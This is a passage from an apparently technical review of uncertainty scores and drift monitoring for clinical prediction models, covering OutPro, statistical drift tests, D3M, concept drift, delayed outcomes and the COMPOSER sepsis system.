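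Blattmann and colleagues object that most distance methods turn each record into a single score through a fixed calculation, which can itself be overconfident. The same objection applies to SNGP, because its hidden layers are also a fixed calculation, and its variance is overconfident if they give two different patients the same representation. The more serious weakness of separate detectors is that they don't measure whether an unusual feature affects the prediction. If a hospital changes its patient numbering or billing codes, they could flag patients whose risk estimates are sound.

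### Counting only the features that affect the prediction

Lu and Ishwaran designed their 2026 method, OutPro, to address this weakness. It starts with a random forest, a large set of decision trees trained to predict the outcome. Each path through a tree is a rule, such as "age over 70 and lactate above 4". The method then works in four steps:

1. It removes one condition from a rule and checks whether the patients who now qualify have different outcomes. If removing a feature's conditions often changes the outcomes, the method keeps that feature and gives it a large weight.
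2. For a new patient, it finds all the rules that the patient satisfies, removes the condition on one selected feature at a time, and counts how often each training patient qualifies.
3. It ranks the training patients by n · Σ p_s(1 − p_s), where n is a patient's total count and p_s is the share of it that came from removing feature s.
4. It averages the new patient's distance from the highest-ranked training patients, by default a tenth of the training set up to a maximum of 5,000, using only the selected features and usually their weights.

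The third step favours training patients who resemble the new one in several ways. If a training patient qualifies twice after the removal of each of three features, n is 6, the sum is 2/3 and the rank score is 4. A patient who also qualifies six times, but always after the same feature is removed, scores 0.

Lu and Ishwaran compared the method with 15 others on 61 datasets with numerical outcomes. It did best when they changed how features varied together or pushed values outside the observed range. Older methods such as the local outlier factor did better when they distorted the extremes of individual features but kept the values within that range. Deep ensembles were not among the leading methods for any of the three changes. The results were more mixed on five cancer datasets with hundreds of gene measurements per patient.

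The tests favoured OutPro in one respect. It concentrates on predictive features, and the researchers altered only the tenth of the features that best predicted the outcome. Much of OutPro's benefit came from selecting and weighting features. Among five versions, the full method had an average rank of 1.84, where 1 is best. An ordinary nearest-neighbour search averaged 2.33 with the selected features and weights, and 4.19 with all features counted equally. A hospital could get much of the improvement by adding feature selection to a simple nearest-neighbour check.

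Lu and Ishwaran's study of oesophageal cancer shows how a familiarity score can mislead when researchers use it to judge treatment. Patients with deeply invasive tumours looked less unusual if surgeons had removed more lymph nodes, which Lu and Ishwaran took as support for removing about 30. But the training set changed with each cutoff. At a cutoff of 0 nodes, they held out every patient with such a tumour and cancer in the lymph nodes. At a cutoff of 30, they held out only those who had had at least 30 nodes removed, so the training set contained many patients with the same disease. That alone could make the held-out patients look more familiar, whether or not removing more nodes helped them.

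Selecting features by relevance also misses changes in features that were absent from the training data. If the training hospital never measured a blood marker, the forest cannot learn that the marker matters, and the method will ignore it when a new laboratory starts to report it. The same happens with a drug that no training patient received. A check on all the features might catch both changes, but it would also flag more differences that don't affect the prediction.

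## Detecting drift across batches of records

An uncertainty score that barely separates unfamiliar patients from familiar ones can still show that a hospital's patients have changed. Averaging hundreds of scores largely cancels out chance differences between patients, as in the earlier example of average age. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should monitor their models with two-sample tests. Such a test compares recent records with older ones and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.

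### How weak scores add up

The hospital needs a reference set of uncertainty scores from familiar patients whose records were not used in training. It then replaces each new patient's score with its percentile in that set, so a score higher than 70% of the reference scores becomes 0.7. If the new patients are similar to the reference patients, the percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.289.

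If the patients have changed, the average percentile estimates the detection AUROC, because both measure the chance that a new record scores higher than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 0.55 is nearly useless for flagging one patient. But the average percentile of m patients varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.289/√m, so the same small difference from 0.5 becomes clear in a large batch.

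| Patients in the batch | Standard deviation of the average percentile | Distance of 0.55 from 0.5, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.289 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.029 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 5.5 |

This comparison is the Mann–Whitney U test, one of several that Dolin and colleagues list. The average can be 0.55 even if only some patients have changed. For example, if 80% of the patients were familiar and 20% came from a new group with a detection AUROC of 0.75, the average would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55.

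The test should detect falls in the average percentile as well as rises, because a score that ranks unfamiliar patients as less unusual than familiar ones can still reveal drift in a batch. In the benchmark by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, one network's confidence gave an AUROC of 0.134 for detecting patients from another database. In a batch of 100 such patients, an average percentile of 0.134 would be almost 13 standard deviations below 0.5.

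Averages are poor at detecting a few extreme records. Suppose 5 of 500 patients are newborns who score higher than nearly all the reference patients. The average percentile rises only to about 0.505, an increase of 0.4 standard deviations. Counting the records above the 99th percentile works better, because the hospital would expect 5 and find about 10, a difference of 2.2 standard deviations. Dolin and colleagues recommend the Anderson–Darling test for changes in rare events because it is more sensitive to the ends of a distribution than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

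A hospital could instead test each input feature directly for drift. With 588 features and a 1% false-alarm rate per test, it should expect about six false alarms every month. Using the uncertainty score requires only one test, but the score discards information, and density estimators detected a change of database more reliably in the hospital tests.

### Choosing the batch size and the false-alarm rate

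A hospital that admits 500 patients a month might accept a false alarm in 1% of months. Chance alone moves a normally distributed average more than 2.58 standard deviations from its expected value 1% of the time, so the hospital raises an alarm if the average percentile falls below 0.467 or rises above 0.533. If the true average has risen to 0.55, the hospital has about a 90% chance of raising an alarm in the first month.

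Smaller changes require much larger batches. If only 5% of patients came from the new group instead of 20%, the average percentile would be 0.5125. The difference from 0.5 would be a quarter as large, so the hospital would need 16 times as many patients, or about 7,900, for the same chance of an alarm. At 500 patients a month, that would take about 16 months.

Testing more often can raise an alarm sooner, but each test covers fewer patients and is less likely to detect drift. With weekly batches of 125 patients, the hospital would have about a 26% chance of detecting the rise to 0.55 in any given week and about a 70% chance of detecting it within four weeks. It would also run four tests a month, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm.

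These figures assume a very large reference set. With only 500 reference patients, the chance of detecting the rise in one month falls from 90% to about 56%. A reference set that is unrepresentative by chance also causes the same error every month, so the hospital might get repeated false alarms and mistake them for confirmation of drift.

The calculations also assume that the records are independent, as do all the tests that Dolin and colleagues list. Five hundred stays by 350 patients contain less information than 500 stays by different people, so an analysis that ignores the repeats will raise too many alarms. Seasonal changes can also cause alarms. Dolin and colleagues give seasonal flu as an example of label shift, in which an outcome becomes more or less common but the typical features of patients with that outcome stay the same. A hospital that compares every January with a whole-year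 average may get an alarm each winter, so comparing January with earlier Januaries is better.

### Correcting for repeated tests

Repeating a test with a 1% false-alarm rate raises the chance of at least one false alarm. If the hospital tests once a month, that chance is 1 − 0.99¹², or 11%, over 12 months and 45% over five years. If it tests 20 wards separately each month, the chance is 18% in a single month.

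The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For 20 wards, each test gets a rate of 0.05%, and the alarm limits move from 2.58 to 3.48 standard deviations. Detecting a rise to 0.55 with 90% probability then takes about 750 patients per ward instead of 500. A small ward might need most of a year to see that many.

The Bonferroni correction also requires the hospital to know how many tests it will run, which it can't if monitoring has no planned end. Dolin and colleagues point to methods for an open-ended series of tests, such as SAFFRON, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false. A hospital that can investigate a few false alarms may find this more useful than limiting the chance of even one.

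For gradual drift, it helps to carry evidence over from month to month. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which other researchers have used to track the inputs of medical AI, does this with a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − 0.5)

Here z_t is the number of standard deviations by which month t's average exceeds the expected value. Subtracting 0.5 each month pulls the total back towards zero when nothing has changed. Suppose a slight change adds one standard deviation to every month's average. A chart that raises an alarm when the total reaches 5 will detect the change after about 10 months on average, while separate monthly tests at the 1% level take about 17. The chart also gives fewer false alarms. A second chart with the sign of z_t reversed would detect falls in the average.

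None of these corrections distinguishes important changes from trivial ones. A national service with 50,000 patients a month would raise an alarm at an average percentile of 0.505, even though its predictions might be as good as ever. The service needs to know whether the model now makes more mistakes.

### D3M, an alarm for harmful change

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, designed an alarm for this purpose. Their method, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), should respond when a change in patients makes predictions worse and ignore other changes. It uses a network with a Bayesian last layer, in which only the final layer is random, and works as follows:

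1. Train the network on past patients. Its ordinary prediction for each patient is the outcome with the highest average probability, for example survival if the average risk of death is below 50%.
2. Draw a batch of m records, with replacement, from familiar patients held out of training.
3. For each record, draw random log-odds from the last layer. Divide them by a number called the temperature, convert the result to a risk, and draw an outcome at random with that risk. A risk of 30% gives "death" 30% of the time.
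4. Calculate the share of the batch for which the drawn outcome differs from the ordinary prediction.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the same batch 5,000 times and keep the largest share, the maximum disagreement.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with 1,000 batches, which gives 1,000 reference values.
7. After deployment, collect m new records and calculate their maximum disagreement in the same way. Raise an alarm if it reaches the 90th percentile of the reference values, for a false-alarm rate of 10%.

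The hospital doesn't need outcomes for the new patients and no longer needs the training records. This makes D3M more practical than its closest alternative, Detectron, which must train more networks on the original data for each batch it checks.

### What D3M assumes

D3M rests on the argument that if the deployed network starts to make more mistakes, some other network that fits the training data well will disagree with it more often on the new patients. This assumes that the rule linking a patient's record to the outcome stays the same, and that the set of possible networks includes one that follows this rule perfectly. That network would fit the training data well, and it would disagree with the deployed network more often as the deployed network's errors increased.

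This argument makes three assumptions that may not hold for hospital data. The rule must not change, so the theory excludes concept drift. The record must determine the outcome exactly, but two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. And the method must find the well-fitting network that disagrees most. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this search is impractical and replace it in D3M with random draws. On the heart-disease data, the draws that disagreed most did not fit well. They matched only 65% of the training outcomes, while the deployed network was 76% accurate on held-out patients.

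The proof that more disagreement means more errors also has a gap. It requires the disagreement between two networks to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the deployed network's error rate on familiar patients and κ is the most that the probability of any set of records can differ between the old and new populations. The records on which the two networks disagree are one such set, so their share can rise by at most κ, and no real change in the population can meet the condition.

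The false-alarm guarantee therefore covers only changes after which no well-fitting network disagrees more with the deployed one. If a new group of patients makes other well-fitting networks disagree more with the deployed network, the change counts as harmful under the theory, even if the deployed network's accuracy does not fall. Experiments are needed to determine whether D3M ignores changes that do not reduce accuracy.

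### Random outcomes bring ordinary noise into the statistic

Step 3 draws an outcome at random instead of taking the more likely one. Nguyen and colleagues added the random draw because the last layer alone produced too little disagreement, with a maximum of about 5% for both familiar and harmful batches. The draw raised the maximum to between 30% and 50% for familiar batches, and harmful ones were often 5 to 10 percentage points higher.

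The random draw also introduces aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness of outcomes. If every version of the network gives a patient a 30% risk of death, the ordinary prediction is survival, but the drawn outcome will still differ from it 30% of the time.

At a temperature of 1, the spread of the sampled risks doesn't affect the disagreement. The sampled risks for the earlier patients A and B ranged from 48% to 52% and from 10% to 90%, but both sets average 50%, so a randomly drawn outcome is death half the time for either patient. D3M draws each record's log-odds separately, so the disagreement across a whole batch also depends only on the patients' average risks. If each repetition had used one set of weights for every patient in the batch, the spread would still have affected the disagreement, because some versions of the network would have disagreed about many patients at once. The researchers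 used a temperature of 1 for both of their tests on tables of patient data.

With those settings, D3M detects whether predictions have moved closer to 50%. This is a sensible warning if the predicted risks are accurate. For patients given a 30% risk of death, the network predicts survival and should be wrong 30% of the time, so the average disagreement equals the error rate implied by the predicted risks. The alarm fails if the network becomes confidently wrong, as many networks did on corrupted records. It can also go off when patients are familiar but sicker. If the average risk in a ward rose from 5% to 15%, with nobody's risk above 50%, the average disagreement would triple.

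Higher temperatures push all the risks towards 50% and make this noise worse. On a set of photographs, raising the temperature from 2 to 10 cut the detection rate from almost 100% to 34%. Making the whole network Bayesian produced enough disagreement without random outcomes, but it took about 17 minutes on the heart-disease data, compared with about a second for the Bayesian last layer.

### Results on heart-disease data

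Nguyen and colleagues trained D3M to predict heart disease from nine features, such as age, cholesterol and maximum heart rate, using patients from Cleveland and Hungary. They then drew batches from patients in Switzerland and at a veterans' hospital in Long Beach, where the network's accuracy was 11 percentage points lower. The table shows the share of these harmful batches that each method detected when allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%.

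| Method | 10 records | 20 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Detectron | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Classifier trained to tell new records from old | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Ensemble entropy | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Deep-kernel maximum mean discrepancy | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

The ensemble method applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the entropy of the predictions. Maximum mean discrepancy uses a kernel, here learned by a neural network, to measure the difference between two sets of records.

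D3M was best with 10 records, but its results varied greatly between training runs. The standard deviations were 0.19, 0.28 and 0.33 for the three batch sizes, compared with at most 0.05 for the other methods. This variation probably explains why detection appeared to get worse when the batch grew from 10 records to 20. A hospital would train the network only once and wouldn't know whether it had a good run. The detection rate rose to 0.93 with 100 records and 0.99 with 200, where it hardly varied between runs, so D3M is better suited to monthly batches than to daily ones.

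Even these figures are somewhat optimistic. For each batch size, the researchers chose the settings that best combined few false alarms with a high detection rate. Measuring the detection rate requires examples of the harmful change, so a hospital could not tune D3M this way for a change that has not happened yet. The researchers also counted only training runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on new patients similar to the familiar ones, and kept training until they had ten such runs. A hospital could apply this rule, since it needs only familiar patients.

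The classifier detects any difference between two populations, harmful or not, so its 98% detection rate with 50 records is a less fair standard for judging D3M than a direct check of accuracy. If the hospital knew the correct diagnoses for 50 of the new patients, and accuracy had fallen from 76% to 65%, a simple test with the same false-alarm rate would detect the fall about 69% of the time. D3M had about the same detection rate without using any of the new patients' diagnoses.

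### Harmless and harmful change in hospital records

The most relevant test used GEMINI, a collection of records from general medical wards. It covered more than 200,000 patients in seven hospitals, with about 900 features per patient, including laboratory results and vital signs from the first 48 hours. The network predicted death within 14 days, and D3M checked batches of 200 patients with a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%.

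In one experiment, the researchers trained the network on admissions up to mid-2017 and tested it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The patients and their treatment changed, especially during the pandemic, but the network's performance hardly fell. D3M had a low false-alarm rate, while deep-kernel maximum mean discrepancy and relative Mahalanobis distance raised more alarms, which would have led a hospital relying on either method to investigate a model that still worked.

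In another experiment, the researchers trained a network only on patients aged 18 to 52, then replaced between 20% and 100% of the test patients with people over 85. The network's performance fell as the share of older patients rose, and D3M detected this harmful change about as well as the strongest competing methods.

Together, these results are good evidence that D3M can separate some harmful changes from harmless ones. But a simpler method, charting the average predicted risk, might have given much the same alarms, and a hospital should try that first. Within 14 days, 0.8% of the youngest group died, compared with 7.8% of the oldest. In the experiment over time, the death rate stayed between 3.0% and 4.5%. Since D3M responds to average predicted risks, it would be expected to react to the older patients but not to the passage of time.

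The age experiment also depends on what counts as harm, and in the theory behind D3M, harm means wrong yes-or-no predictions. A model that predicted survival for everyone would be right for 99.2% of the youngest patients and 92.2% of the oldest, so its error rate would rise almost tenfold without the model getting worse at judging risk. A hospital that uses predicted risks to set priorities would care more about whether those risks are accurate and rank patients in the right order.

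*CFD-Guided Detection of Concept Drift in Multimodal Physiologic Signals* (Adewumi, Oladunni and colleagues, 2026) gives mixed support for using uncertainty to separate harmful from harmless changes in heart signals. The researchers altered recordings of the heart's electrical activity and of the pulse. They labelled some alterations harmless, such as noise or a wandering baseline, and others harmful, such as changes that imitate a heart attack. Uncertainty from 30 MC dropout passes agreed with the labels in 86.7% of 35,000 cases, compared with 87.9% for the researchers' own method and 79.3% for maximum mean discrepancy.

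On intensive-care recordings from MIMIC-III, however, an uncertainty score based on predicted probabilities agreed in only 47.8% of cases. That score differed from the dropout score, so the two percentages do not show how one method varies between datasets. The labels also reflected the type of alteration, not the patient's condition. Real deterioration and a loose sensor may be harder to tell apart.

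### Filtering records during the pandemic

A hospital can also respond to drift by setting aside uncertain records instead of raising an alarm for the whole batch. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) tested this on Mexican COVID-19 records grouped by quarter. The researchers updated a neural network as each quarter's data arrived. For each training period, they used MC dropout to estimate the distribution of epistemic uncertainty and set a threshold at its 95th percentile. They applied the network and its threshold to other quarters.

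In every combination of training and test period, macro-F1 was higher for records below the uncertainty threshold. This measure balances missed cases against false positives and gives each outcome equal weight. Performance on these records stayed almost constant over time. The flagged records contained most of the errors.

This result is useful, but it shows that uncertainty can rank errors, not that it can detect drift. Removing the records with the most uncertain predictions should improve performance on the rest even in quarters when the patients have not changed. A test of drift detection would compare the share of flagged records in each quarter with the expected 5% and check whether that share rose when performance fell.

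Simple arithmetic suggests that the share of flagged records may well have risen. If the software flags 50 of 1,000 records, it can catch at most 50 errors. Those can be most of the errors only if there are fewer than 100 in total, an overall error rate below 10%. So either the network was very accurate or the software flagged well over 5% of later records. In the second case, the number of flags would itself have been a sign of drift, and clinicians would have had to review many more patients to keep performance stable.

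Part of any rise could also come from the threshold, if the researchers set it on records that the network had trained on.

### Concept drift leaves the scores unchanged

Suppose a hospital admits 500 patients a month and its model predicts an average risk of death of 10%, or 50 deaths. A new treatment then halves mortality, and 25 patients die. The patients' ages, blood pressures and laboratory results are the same as before, so variance, mutual information, log-odds variance and D3M's maximum disagreement do not change.

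Neither a larger batch nor a more exact posterior would help, because the information is missing from the inputs. The scores could change only if the treatment also changed the records, for example by adding a drug that no training patient had received. Even then, the alarm would indicate a new drug but would not show that the predicted risks were now double the true risks.

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, illustrate the problem with a simulation. They used a survey of mental health among technology workers to train decision-tree models to predict which respondents had sought treatment. They also used the survey to build a statistical model to generate artificial respondents, then weakened one relationship in that model. The artificial respondents still reported that their mental health interfered with their work as often as before, but those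 who did so became less likely to seek treatment. The researchers weakened the relationship by up to 50% over 20 steps, generating 500 new respondents at each step.

The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to 0.69. Precision generally fell below 0.70, the lowest value the researchers had set as acceptable, once the relationship had weakened by about 35%. In 50 repetitions, the amount of weakening at which this happened was mostly between 21% and 44%.

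The researchers ran three kinds of input monitor, and none gave a reliable warning. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the three most influential features found no significant change. A monitor that compressed all the features and measured how well it could rebuild them never raised an alarm. The third calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, for each of 22 features. It raised alarms at 14 of the 21 stages, including some when precision had hardly changed. All 14 were false alarms, because the simulation left the inputs' distribution unchanged. Checking that many features at once without correcting for multiple comparisons makes false alarms more likely.

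The overall share of respondents who had sought treatment also changed little, so a hospital in a similar position could not rely on its total number of deaths to detect drift. It would have to compare each outcome with the prediction for that patient.

The simulation used survey answers and tree models and did not test an uncertainty score. Its conclusion still applies to stochastic networks, because the distribution of any score calculated only from the inputs and fixed weights stays the same if the input distribution does. The simulation also gives an example of how far performance can fall without any change in the input distribution.

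### Monitoring with delayed outcomes

Once outcomes arrive, the hospital can easily detect the new treatment. Among 500 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, the number of deaths varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 6.7. If 25 patients die instead of the expected 50, the count is 3.7 standard deviations too low, which is enough for an alarm after one month of complete outcomes.

Halving every patient's risk leaves their ranking by risk unchanged, so the mortality AUROC might barely change. Comparing observed deaths with predicted deaths shows the drop in risk.

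Smaller changes take far longer to confirm. If mortality fell from 10% to 9%, the hospital would need outcomes for about 13,400 patients to have a 90% chance of an alarm at the 1% level. At 500 patients a month, that would take more than two years.

Averages can also hide a large change in a small group, as Dolin and colleagues warn. Suppose the treatment helps only 40 of the 500 monthly patients, and their risk of death falls from 20% to 10%. The whole hospital would then have 46 deaths a month instead of 50, a difference that would take about three and a half years to detect. Within the group, the fall from 8 deaths a month to 4 could be detected after about six months. The hospital would have to choose which group to test in advance or correct for testing many groups.

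Dolin and colleagues suggest testing whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance that clinicians set beforehand. If the tolerance is three percentage points of accuracy, the alarm requires evidence of a fall greater than three points. In large hospitals, this avoids alarms for trivial changes. They also describe a test that compares the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes between two periods. It can reveal concept drift, but only if the inputs have stayed the same. If the inputs have changed too, the test cannot show which change caused the difference.

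Monitoring outcomes has the drawback that they take time to arrive. Lafrance and colleagues measured the effect of this wait by delaying the information they gave to an outcome monitor. The monitor raised an alarm when precision fell by more than five percentage points. They assumed 300 new respondents a day, so each step lasted about 1.7 days.

| Delay before outcomes arrive | First alarm |
|---|---|
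| None | Step 6, after about 10 days |
| One week | Step 10, after about 17 days |
| One month | None within the 20 steps |
| One year | None within the 20 steps |

With a one-month delay, no alarm occurred, partly because the simulation covered only about five weeks. The delay would have moved an alarm from step 6 to about step 24. It matters most when a model deteriorates quickly, as in this simulation. If a treatment spreads through a hospital over two years, waiting a month for outcomes makes little difference.

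How long a hospital must wait for outcomes depends on what the model predicts. Deaths in hospital are usually known within weeks. The Japanese checkup models predicted disease a year ahead, and the prostate cancer models predicted deaths over 13 years. A hospital that relied only on outcomes to check a 13-year prediction would probably replace the model before the first full results arrived. For such predictions, monitoring inputs and uncertainty may provide the only early warning, even though it misses concept drift.

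Lafrance and colleagues propose using their simulation before deployment to identify which relationships a model depends on. Their classifier broke down when one relationship weakened but tolerated a 50% weakening of each of the four others they tested. A hospital could use such a test to decide which treatments or referral habits to watch. However, the test covers only the changes someone thinks to simulate, and its results depend on how well the simulation matches real patients.

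Outcomes can also mislead. If a model predicts that a patient is likely to die and doctors respond with treatment that saves the patient, the correct prediction looks like a false positive. The model appears worse when doctors respond more effectively, so the hospital also needs to record what its staff did after each warning.

Where outcomes require a chart review or an extra test, the hospital can shorten the wait by checking only a sample of patients. Dolin and colleagues mention using model uncertainty to make such checks more efficient. Choosing the patients with the most uncertain predictions is a reasonable way to find errors caused by unfamiliar records but a poor way to find concept drift, which can affect patients for whom the network's predictions all agree. At least part of the sample should therefore be random.

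## Acting on flags in clinical safety monitoring

A clinician may have only minutes to respond to a flag on one patient, while the team that receives a drift alarm can take days or weeks to find out what has changed.

### What happens after a flag on one patient

A hospital could handle a flagged record in five steps:

1. Check the data. The software looks for impossible values, wrong units and missing results. If someone typed 10 instead of 1, a nurse corrects the entry and the software recalculates the risk.
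2. Decide what to display. If the flag remains, the software shows the predicted risk, shows it with a warning, or withholds it, following rules that the hospital set in advance.
3. Review the patient. The clinician assesses the patient without relying on the prediction, and may order more tests.
4. Log the event. The software stores the record, the model version, the uncertainty score and what it displayed, and the clinician adds the decision.
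5. Audit the log. Every few months, a safety team checks how often flags led to a corrected entry or a different decision, and whether predictions were worse for flagged patients than for unflagged patients with similar predicted risks.

The audit also needs a random sample of unflagged patients, because flagged records alone can't reveal what the flag missed.

For the second step, *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking what share of a patient's sampled risks falls on each side of the treatment threshold. If treatment starts at 5% and the sampled risks run from 0.1% to 2%, as they did for patient C, the disagreement among samples doesn't affect the decision. If 60% of the samples fall below the threshold and 40% above it, another test may be worthwhile. This works only if the samples cover the plausible risks,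 which they may not for an unfamiliar patient.

### Withholding a prediction can do harm

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding doubtful predictions partly protected clinicians from the AI's mistakes. But when predictions were withheld, clinicians also missed more cases and undertreated patients compared with clinicians working without AI. This contradicts developers' frequent assumption that clinicians who receive no prediction will work as they would have without AI.

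The harm came from how clinicians responded to the missing predictions, so a more accurate rule for withholding them would not necessarily help. The AI made several predictions for each case and withheld only some, so clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The harm appeared only among clinicians who had not used AI before, but they may have differed from experienced users in other ways.

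When the software withholds a prediction, a hospital should avoid leaving the space blank. It could instead display a message that no reliable estimate is available and that the patient needs the usual full assessment. Kompa and colleagues propose a milder option, in which the software still shows the prediction but adds a request for a human to look again. This keeps the information available, but a number marked as unreliable may still influence the clinician.

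### What happens after a drift alarm

| | Flag on one patient | Drift alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Who responds | Treating clinician | Team that maintains the model |
| First check | This patient's entries | Changes in equipment, units, software or admissions |
| Further evidence | Examination and tests | Outcomes for a sample of recent patients |
| Possible actions | Correct the record; qualify or withhold the prediction | Recalibrate, retrain or suspend the model |

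The first check may end the investigation. For example, if a laboratory has started reporting glucose in different units, the team should convert the values and leave the model unchanged. An alarm from a method such as D3M is evidence that predictions have become worse, but it doesn't identify the cause, so it should not trigger retraining automatically.

If the model still ranks patients well but its predicted risks are too high, recalibration may be enough. For example, if patients with a predicted risk of 10% now die 5% of the time, subtracting 0.75 from every patient's log-odds lowers a predicted risk of 10% to 5%, and one of 40% to 24%. The team has to check the 24% figure against outcomes too, because whatever halved the lower risk may have had a different effect on sicker patients.

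If the relation between records and outcomes has changed in more complicated ways, the team must retrain the model. Retraining changes the uncertainty scores, so the team must also set a new threshold and collect new reference scores. If the model could harm patients before the investigation ends, the hospital should suspend it, as the University of Michigan did with its sepsis alerts in 2020.

### COMPOSER, a system that can decline to predict

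The sepsis model COMPOSER provides evidence from real use. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves survival. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes the model as a neural network that estimates a patient's risk every hour but can label a record "indeterminate" instead.

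COMPOSER first gives less weight to older measurements and condenses the record into a short list of numbers. It compares this list with two stored sets of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each set, it calculates the share of examples that are at least as unusual as the new record. If the share is 5% or less for both sets, COMPOSER withholds the prediction.

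COMPOSER identifies unfamiliar patients with a conformal check rather than the spread of a stochastic network's predictions, so its results are evidence about declining to predict for those patients, not about using variance to find them.

The check also lacks the usual 5% limit on false alarms, because the researchers chose the stored examples by how complete the records were and how well the network predicted them, rather than at random. They did this to catch as much sepsis as possible. COMPOSER marked 14% to 25% of hourly records across the test groups as indeterminate and made no prediction for them. This happened about half as often during the hours when patients were developing sepsis. In the median test group, only 1.1% of sepsis patients had every relevant hour marked indeterminate.

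In intensive-care records from a second hospital system, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary network. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the share of alarms that were correct was almost the same (24.3% against 23.0%). If both measures counted the same alarms, correct alarms must have fallen by nearly the same proportion as false ones. The networks also differed in more than the conformal check, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the check.

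### Clinical results

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied COMPOSER in two San Diego emergency departments. The model alerted nurses, who decided whether to call a doctor. Before it went live in December 2022, doctors reviewed its output in a silent trial and the team adjusted it.

The study compared 5,065 sepsis patients from before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. Hospital mortality was 9.5% after the launch, while a statistical model predicted 11.4% without COMPOSER (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The difference of 1.9 percentage points corresponds to 22 more survivors. Staff also completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments for 53.4% of patients, compared with an expected 48.4%.

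These results are encouraging but uncertain. Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 percentage points. The rest of the estimated benefit depends on the statistical model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The study was not randomised, and mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

The COMPOSER study also compared the whole alert system with no alert system, so the benefit could have come from the sepsis predictions, the work with nurses or greater attention to sepsis. To isolate the effect of declining to predict, researchers would have to compare COMPOSER with and without its conformal check and follow the patients it marked as indeterminate.

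The hospital's monitoring is a useful model for others. A dashboard tracks the median of every input feature, and every two weeks the team checks the alert's sensitivity and the share of its alarms that are correct. If performance falls below set limits, the plan calls for retraining. This had not been necessary when the study appeared. Shashikumar and colleagues had also suggested using a rise in the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate records as a trigger.

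A later version of COMPOSER looks for more information when a case is doubtful. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), a language model read the clinical notes whenever COMPOSER's risk score was between 0.5 and 0.75. The system raised an alarm for these patients only if the notes supported sepsis and suggested a bacterial infection. In 754 emergency visits after deployment, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 25.1% to 58.2%, while sensitivity stayed at 70.8%. The system counted cases as uncertain when their scores were close to the alarm threshold, so the result is limited evidence about unfamiliar patients. But it shows that a second source of information can be more useful than a warning alone.

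### Referring uncertain cases to a clinician

Ruhe, Ulmer, Lindenmeyer and their colleagues ran their tests of variance-based scores on stored records, so they could not measure whether a flag changed a doctor's decision or a patient's outcome. Popat and Ive came closer by simulating referrals of uncertain dementia and depression predictions to a clinician.

For dementia, the researchers' best ensemble classified about 83% of transcripts correctly. Referring the most uncertain 10% of cases to a clinician raised its accuracy on the rest by more than three percentage points, and referring less than 20% raised it above the best earlier result of 88.1%. However, the researchers measured accuracy only on the cases the ensemble kept, and assumed that a clinician would get all the others right.

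Suppose a model classifies 83 of 100 patients correctly, then refers 20 of the 100 to a clinician, including 12 it had classified correctly. It is right about 71 of the remaining 80, or 89%. If the clinician also gets only 12 of the 20 difficult cases right, the total is still 83, so the referrals have not improved overall accuracy.

The depression test came closer to this situation, because several experts had labelled each discharge summary and disagreed on about 10% of them. The researchers simulated a clinician who was right 90% of the time, about as often as the model. Referring the model's most uncertain cases to this clinician did not clearly improve the combined result. Referral worked better when the researchers withheld the cases on which the experts disagreed, raising the F1 score by 5.5%. But this method relied on the experts' actual disagreements, which a hospital wouldn't know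 in advance, and there were too few examples to train a model to predict them.

Ambiguous cases also need a different response from unfamiliar ones when they are flagged. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* describes a sepsis mortality model that refers patients when it cannot rule out either survival or death. Such a patient may be familiar, in which case a search for data errors would probably find nothing.

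### Variance as a number of similar patients

A clinician may not know what to make of a predictive variance of 0.002. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, translate it into a number of similar patients. If N patients each have a risk p, the share who have the outcome varies by chance with a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Setting this equal to the variance of the prediction, v, gives the effective sample size:

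N = p(1 − p) / v

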